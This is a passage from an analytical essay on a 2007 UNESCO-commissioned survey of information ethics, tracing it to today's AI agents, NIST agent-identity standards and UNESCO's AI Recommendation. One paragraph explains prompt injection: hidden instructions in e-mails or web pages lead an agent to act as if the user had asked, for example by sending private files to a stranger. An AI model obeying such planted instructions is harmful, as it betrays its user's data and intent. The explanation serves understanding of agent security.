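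The survey was less good at predicting how people would give instructions. Its customer clicks an icon that stands for a particular package of data. South points out that such a click is a clear record of what the user agreed to. An AI agent may get only a sentence, such as "Book my travel for the upcoming conference", and has to work out which sites to visit, what to reveal and how much to spend.

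This makes consent harder. The survey offered a choice between supervising every exchange and letting exchanges run automatically. In one of South's examples, a marketing analyst tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it will attract the most clicks, and the agent makes hundreds of changes in seconds. If the agent asks permission each time, the analyst will soon approve everything without reading, but if it never asks, the analyst has no control. South suggests setting limits in advance, such as a maximum budget, and having the system ask only when the agent attempts something unusual.

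A payment protocol from Google takes a related approach, but its records prove what the customer asked for, whereas the survey's tokens prove facts about the customer. The customer signs a record of the general instruction and then a second record approving the particular purchase. The agent can produce the second record itself only if the purchase exactly meets the conditions in the first.

The survey's tokens also don't show whether a person or a program did the buying. South found that services today often can't distinguish an agent's actions from its user's. The white paper recommends tokens that name both, so that a bank could see who authorised a payment and which program made it. But such detailed records would also make it easier to profile the user, which is the danger the survey attributes to collusion. And if an agent has passed part of a job to other agents, the user may have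 no quick way to withdraw permission from all of them. South's partial solution is a credential that stops working after a fixed number of uses.

The survey's largest omission is software that learns from data. Rundle and Conley mostly assumed that programs would follow labels and rules written by people. They came closest to departing from this assumption when they predicted that machines would increasingly create the vocabulary of labels themselves. But learning systems were already in everyday use. In April 2006, while the survey was still in preparation, Google launched a translation service that had learned from existing translations, including United Nations documents. Rundle and Conley correctly expected powerful computers to make translation widely available, but they didn't foresee that the computers would do this by learning from examples. Today's language models can interpret ordinary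 text without labels, so agents can do much of what the semantic web was meant to enable, even on pages that nobody has prepared for them.

The survey's remedy also works less well for machines that learn. A model trained on people's writing doesn't store it as separate records that a program could label and protect. It may infer from someone's shopping that they are ill, without any record of the illness. Developers can't give such a model a rule to respect rights and be sure it will always follow it, so they have to train it to behave well and then test whether it does.

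An agent that reads ordinary text has another weakness, called prompt injection. Someone hides an instruction in an e-mail or a web page, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. A stranger could use this to get an agent to send them private files, without help from a dishonest shop or identity provider. The survey's table mentions the risk of "compromised computers", but a prompt injection attacker only needs to write something that the agent will read.

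Standards bodies are still working on these problems. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to handle agents that act "on behalf of" someone. They also asked how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, and how to judge the sensitivity of data once an agent has combined it from several sources. In March, the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST of a gap between what people expected of agents and what developers had built.

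Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that NIST received more than 600 formal responses to its draft. In November, NIST's demonstration project was still being planned. The project will begin with agents inside organisations, where their actions are easier to see and control. Booth and colleagues deferred agents for individuals to a possible later stage. These are the kind of agents that the survey had imagined and that OpenAI and Meta now offer.

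## What did it recommend, and what came of it?

Rundle and Conley addressed their recommendations to UNESCO. They asked it to:

- set up an advisory board on infoethics, with leading technologists, ethicists, children and young people;
- bring technologists together to protect personal data;
- prepare a worldwide code of ethics for the information society;
- study how different countries regulate network neutrality, and what sort of networks result;
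- publicise the ethical side of international rule-making and technical standards;
- educate the public about the state of technology, and encourage open file formats.

### The board and the public

The board was supposed to give UNESCO regular advice from people who understood the technology, without the politics that slow large international meetings. It would be small but would publish its main points on a website and send printed summaries to places without internet access.

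The reasons for including children appear in the survey's annex, which summarises an interview with David Reed, a computer scientist who helped develop one of the internet's main design principles. Reed argued that organisations ask only their leaders to make decisions, although leaders often know little about what is happening below them. Armies and large companies had bought the first computers, so software was designed around their belief that orders and permissions should come from the top. When the military put its rules into software, the work broke down, because people had always got things done by bending those rules.

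Reed thought that people under 20 understood new technology better than their elders, and that society should at least listen to them if it couldn't let them vote. This argument is only partly convincing, because a teenager may be very good at using a phone without knowing what the phone company does with the data. A better reason to listen to children is that they will live with the decisions longest and have no other say in them.

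Reed's case for public education starts from how easily people can form groups online. Among *n* people there are 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 possible groups of two or more, so ten people could form 1,013 groups and eleven could form about twice as many. Reed concluded that making groups easy to form creates a lot of value. The formula exaggerates that value, since hardly anyone would want to join most of the possible groups. But Reed also noted that the same networks spread spam and viruses. Releasing a "counter virus" to destroy a harmful one might be as bad as the original problem, just as spraying DDT on mosquitoes also killed birds. Reed preferred to teach everyone how the system worked, so that people could respond locally when part of it failed.

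Rundle and Conley asked whether the public has a right to know the state of technology and, if so, how anyone could put that right into effect. They also wanted UNESCO to support open formats such as OpenDocument, which any company's software may read and write, so that people would not be tied to one supplier.

The proposed study of network neutrality could have compared European and American policy. The European Union has required internet providers to treat traffic equally since 2016, with some exceptions. In the United States, regulators adopted and repealed federal rules as governments changed, until an appeals court struck the rules down in January 2025.

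### Why law would not be enough

The recommendation on personal data has the most developed argument. Companies were about to release new identity management tools that other technologies would build on, so early mistakes would spread. Data protection commissioners from many countries had already called for international principles in their Montreux Declaration of September 2005, and programmers working on identity systems wanted to know which principles their code should support.

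Principles for protecting personal data already existed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, had adopted eight in 1980, including limits on what organisations may collect, a requirement to specify what the data is for, and a person's right to see their own records. The OECD's guidelines are not binding. The Council of Europe's 1981 convention on personal data binds the countries that ratify it, but only 33 had done so when Rundle and Conley were writing.

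The survey argued that even rules binding every country would not be enough, because a law can't guarantee what machines around the world do with data. A medical record can pass through servers in several countries in a second, and no regulator will inspect them all. The survey therefore recommended that UNESCO work with the web's main standards body and with universities to help the industry build tools that would enforce the protections "where law falls short".

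This is a good argument for supporting law with software, but the failure of "Do Not Track" showed that software also needs legal backing. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, combines the two by requiring organisations to build data protection into their systems from the design stage. Its drafters had many other sources for that idea, and nothing connects it to the survey.

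### The press and the blogs

Journalists and bloggers noticed the survey but hardly argued with it. In *Technology could hurt human rights, says UNESCO study*, on the technology site ITPro, Kobie attributed the survey's arguments to UNESCO ("UNESCO argues"), although the disclaimer states that the opinions are the authors' own. The mistake was understandable, since UNESCO had commissioned the survey, supplied the goals and written the foreword. Kobie also reported that a code of ethics "must be developed". The survey is less definite, as its heading refers only to "examining the possibilities" of a code, while the text below recommends preparing one.

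Blogs on law and technology mostly repeated UNESCO's description. One post, *UNESCO Survey* (2007), called the report a discussion paper, listed the technologies and quoted the foreword. Another, *Infoethics, Open Access, ODF and Open Source* (2007), called it "something you might not expect from UNESCO every day". Stephen Downes, who had recommended the report for class discussion rather than for depth, offered to join the advisory board, but joked that working with international agencies seemed to require membership of a "secret decoder-ring club". His joke has some basis, because Rundle and Conley don't explain how UNESCO should choose the board.

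An online library of media literacy resources also lists Rundle and Conley's survey, with a description taken largely from the foreword.

### DIODE

Scholars seem to have used the survey rarely. The most substantial case is the assessment method that Harris and colleagues published in 2011 for BCS, the British professional body for computing. Companies and government departments kept asking a BCS panel about the ethics of new technologies, and the panel thought that they should learn to answer such questions themselves. It looked for a ready-made method, found very little, and wrote its own, called DIODE after its five stages:

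1. **Definitions.** The assessor describes the technology or project and states the ethical questions.
2. **Issues.** They identify everyone who might be affected, consult them where appropriate, and examine risks and rewards. This covers both the consequences and any rights or duties at stake.
3. **Options.** They consider the choices, which often include going ahead with safeguards or later checks.
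4. **Decisions.** They look again at minority interests, then record the decision, the reasons for it and what would make them reopen it.
5. **Explanations.** They tell the people concerned, and publish the assessment if they can.

The checklist has two versions, one for a technology in general and one for a particular project. An employer that wanted to use door-badge records in disciplinary cases, as employers in the RAND study did, would use the project version. It would have to count its staff among the people affected and consider telling them about the new use. None of the employers that RAND found reusing such records had told their staff.

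Harris and colleagues describe the survey as "not providing a framework itself", but credit it with useful input and note that it is anchored in the Universal Declaration. It seems very likely that they also took their selection of the Declaration's articles from the survey. Their table of ethical concerns cites 11 articles, exactly the 11 that Rundle and Conley had selected. Anyone assessing information technology would include privacy and free expression, but the two lists also leave out the same articles. Both omit Article 8, on remedies, and Article 10, on fair hearings, even though the table includes the European Union's right to "an effective remedy and to a fair trial", which it matches with Article 11 alone.

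They also added things the survey lacked. They used the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights alongside the Declaration, because the Charter has articles on personal data and the environment. Their checklist asks users to compare rewards with risks, though it still leaves them to decide which matters more. By 2011 only people with some background in business ethics had tested DIODE, and several of them doubted that other users could teach themselves the method.

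The philosopher Philip Brey proposed a more systematic approach in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2012). Brey would study a technology at three levels, which for radio tags would be radio identification in general, a type of device such as the passive tag, and a use such as tracking hospital visitors. This helps separate problems that come with any version of the technology from those caused by one design or use. The analyst forecasts what people are likely to build and do, with help from experts and futures research. The analyst then compares the forecasts with a checklist of moral values and assesses how important the resulting problems are and how the values conflict.

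Rundle and Conley had done a rougher version of the forecasting and the comparison with values in Brey's method, but they didn't attempt its last step. Following the method would have led them to rank their concerns. It might not have improved their predictions, since the forecast of 500 billion radio tags a year also came from an expert.

### The draft code of ethics

UNESCO did try to produce a worldwide code, but it had started before the survey came out. *In Search of a Code of Global Information Ethics* (Capurro and Britz, 2010) describes regional meetings in Santo Domingo in December 2006, Tshwane in February 2007, Strasbourg in September 2007 and Hanoi in March 2008. The 2007 draft of the *Proposed Code of Ethics for the Information Society* already contains comments from "the African meeting", presumably the one in Tshwane a month before UNESCO released the survey.

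Governments, companies and other bodies could sign the voluntary code or simply treat it as a moral obligation, and signatories could add their own commitments or withdraw at any time. It recommended that governments promote cheaper internet access for schools and libraries, and that those setting standards favour open ones. It also called for governments and technical standards bodies to combine laws with technology that would give people control over their personal data, much as Rundle and Conley had recommended.

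The wording of the draft code suggests a link to the survey. In the survey's annex, Reed observes that a person's actions have "ramifying and amplifying effects" on people far away, and wants to bring everyone "up to the level where he understands how" the system works. Both phrases reappear in Article 5 of the code, along with the idea of sharing responsibility for "the success of the system as a whole". Three such matches in a short passage are unlikely to be a coincidence. The survey's notes date the Reed material to about March 2006, before any of the regional meetings, so the code's drafters probably borrowed from the survey, or someone worked on both. The draft also repeats the four infoethics goals, but those were already UNESCO's. It doesn't name its authors or mention the survey, so the wording is the only evidence.

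The code got a cool reception. One comment from the African meeting was that the passage on privacy was "too general". About 50 people attended the Strasbourg conference, where the draft was "hardly discussed", according to *Human Rights in the Information Society* (2007), a report by EDRi, a European association of digital rights groups. Speakers there disagreed over whether a voluntary code could deal with worldwide problems, and whether one code could combine the ethical standards of different societies. EDRi also complained that few local people had taken part in the African meeting, but Capurro and Britz, who helped to organise African work on information ethics, recall that more than 90 scholars attended, most of them from Africa.

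In their recommendations, the Strasbourg participants in the European conference on "Ethics and human rights in the information society" (2007) preferred codes "at all levels", written with the people who would have to follow them. They also called for equal treatment of internet traffic and wider ratification of the Council of Europe's convention on personal data. They rejected the idea, accepted in the survey, that the choice of technology is neutral, and asked designers to consider a tool's social consequences from the start.

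Capurro and Britz raised a more basic concern that countries may agree on the word "privacy" but mean different things by it. They gave the example of Buddhist traditions, which understand privacy differently from Western ones. They thought a common declaration was possible and necessary, but feared that a fixed code might replace discussion. Drawing on the philosopher John Ladd, they warned that codes can make people complacent and even cover up irresponsible conduct. Their history of the code does not cite the survey.

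### Governments and the word "ethics"

Some governments were uneasy about the subject. A 2006 American diplomatic cable, later released by WikiLeaks, records a conversation between the American ambassador and Abdul Waheed Khan, who wrote the survey's foreword. The ambassador said that UNESCO's responsibility for the ethics of the information society gave the United States "substantial pause". Khan recalled that critics had "clobbered" UNESCO over ethics for journalists, and acknowledged that "ethics" could be code for censorship. This was a reasonable worry about even a mild draft of a worldwide code, because a government could use a code of ethics to punish reporting it disliked.

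IFAP's council submitted a version of the code to UNESCO's General Conference in 2011, but the conference didn't adopt it as an international standard. In November 2013 the conference passed a related resolution on internet issues, including ethics. *UNESCO and INFOethics* describes how the resolution passed only after a long debate and substantial changes to the text, because many member states feared its effects on national security, innovation and economic growth.

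IFAP now has a working group on information ethics, which is the closest thing to the board the survey proposed. UNESCO's *Information Ethics Working Group (IEWG)* lists 15 members, mostly academics, from countries including Jamaica, Morocco, India, China and Japan. They come from a wider range of countries than the survey's interviewees, but they don't include the children and young people Rundle and Conley wanted. UNESCO's description of the group's origins and aims doesn't mention the survey.

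IFAP also supported a conference on emerging technologies at the University of Hyderabad in September 2021. *Introduction Special Edition on Emerging Technologies and Changing Dynamics of Information* (Jandhyala and Rambhatla, 2022) summarises papers on machine translation for minority languages, access to the internet and bias in AI. One paper proposed ombudsmen to deal with bias in datasets and algorithms. These subjects are close to those of the 2007 survey, but the introduction doesn't mention the survey.

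### The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence

UNESCO was more successful with AI. Its Executive Board had asked what other organisations were doing about AI, according to *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo* (2019), UNESCO's preliminary study for an international standard. The study emphasised the United Nations' development goals and the concerns of developing countries. In November 2019, the General Conference decided that a standard on AI ethics would be "timely and relevant", according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). Government experts negotiated the draft online in April and June 2021, and the General Conference adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence that November.

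This was unusually quick. UNESCO had taken six years to pass its 2003 recommendation on multilingualism and access to cyberspace, which some members fiercely opposed. Governments were much more worried about AI in 2019 than they had been about the information society, and this time they had asked for the standard themselves. The departure of the United States from UNESCO at the end of 2018 may also have helped, since it had been very wary in 2006.

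In *UNESCO's humanistic approach to information ethics*, Hu sets out the Recommendation's four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas. Like the survey, the Recommendation starts from human rights and supports diversity, and its first policy area is assessing the ethical impact of a technology. Unlike the survey, it has a principle of proportionality, which requires the use of AI to be appropriate to a legitimate aim and to go no further than necessary. It also states that governments and companies should not use AI for mass surveillance, whereas Rundle and Conley only asked whether watching everyone counted as "arbitrary".

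These similarities don't show that the survey influenced the Recommendation. Both documents draw on the Universal Declaration, as does most of UNESCO's work on ethics, and the Recommendation doesn't cite the survey. The closest institutional connection is IFAP, the programme under which UNESCO catalogued the survey. IFAP's working group contributed expertise to the Recommendation, but there is no evidence that the group passed on anything from the survey.

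The Recommendation remains in effect in 2026. It isn't legally binding, but member states are expected to report on how they have applied it, and UNESCO has helped dozens of them assess whether their laws and institutions are ready for AI. AI is now also the main topic of the part of the World Summit's work that produced the draft code. ITU's *WSIS Action Line C10* (2024), the notice for a session on the ethics of the information society, is mainly about AI and its possible effects in a year when about three billion people were expected to vote.

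The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 but announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026. It was still a member in November 2025, when the General Conference adopted another recommendation, on the ethics of neurotechnology, which covers devices that read or alter brain activity.
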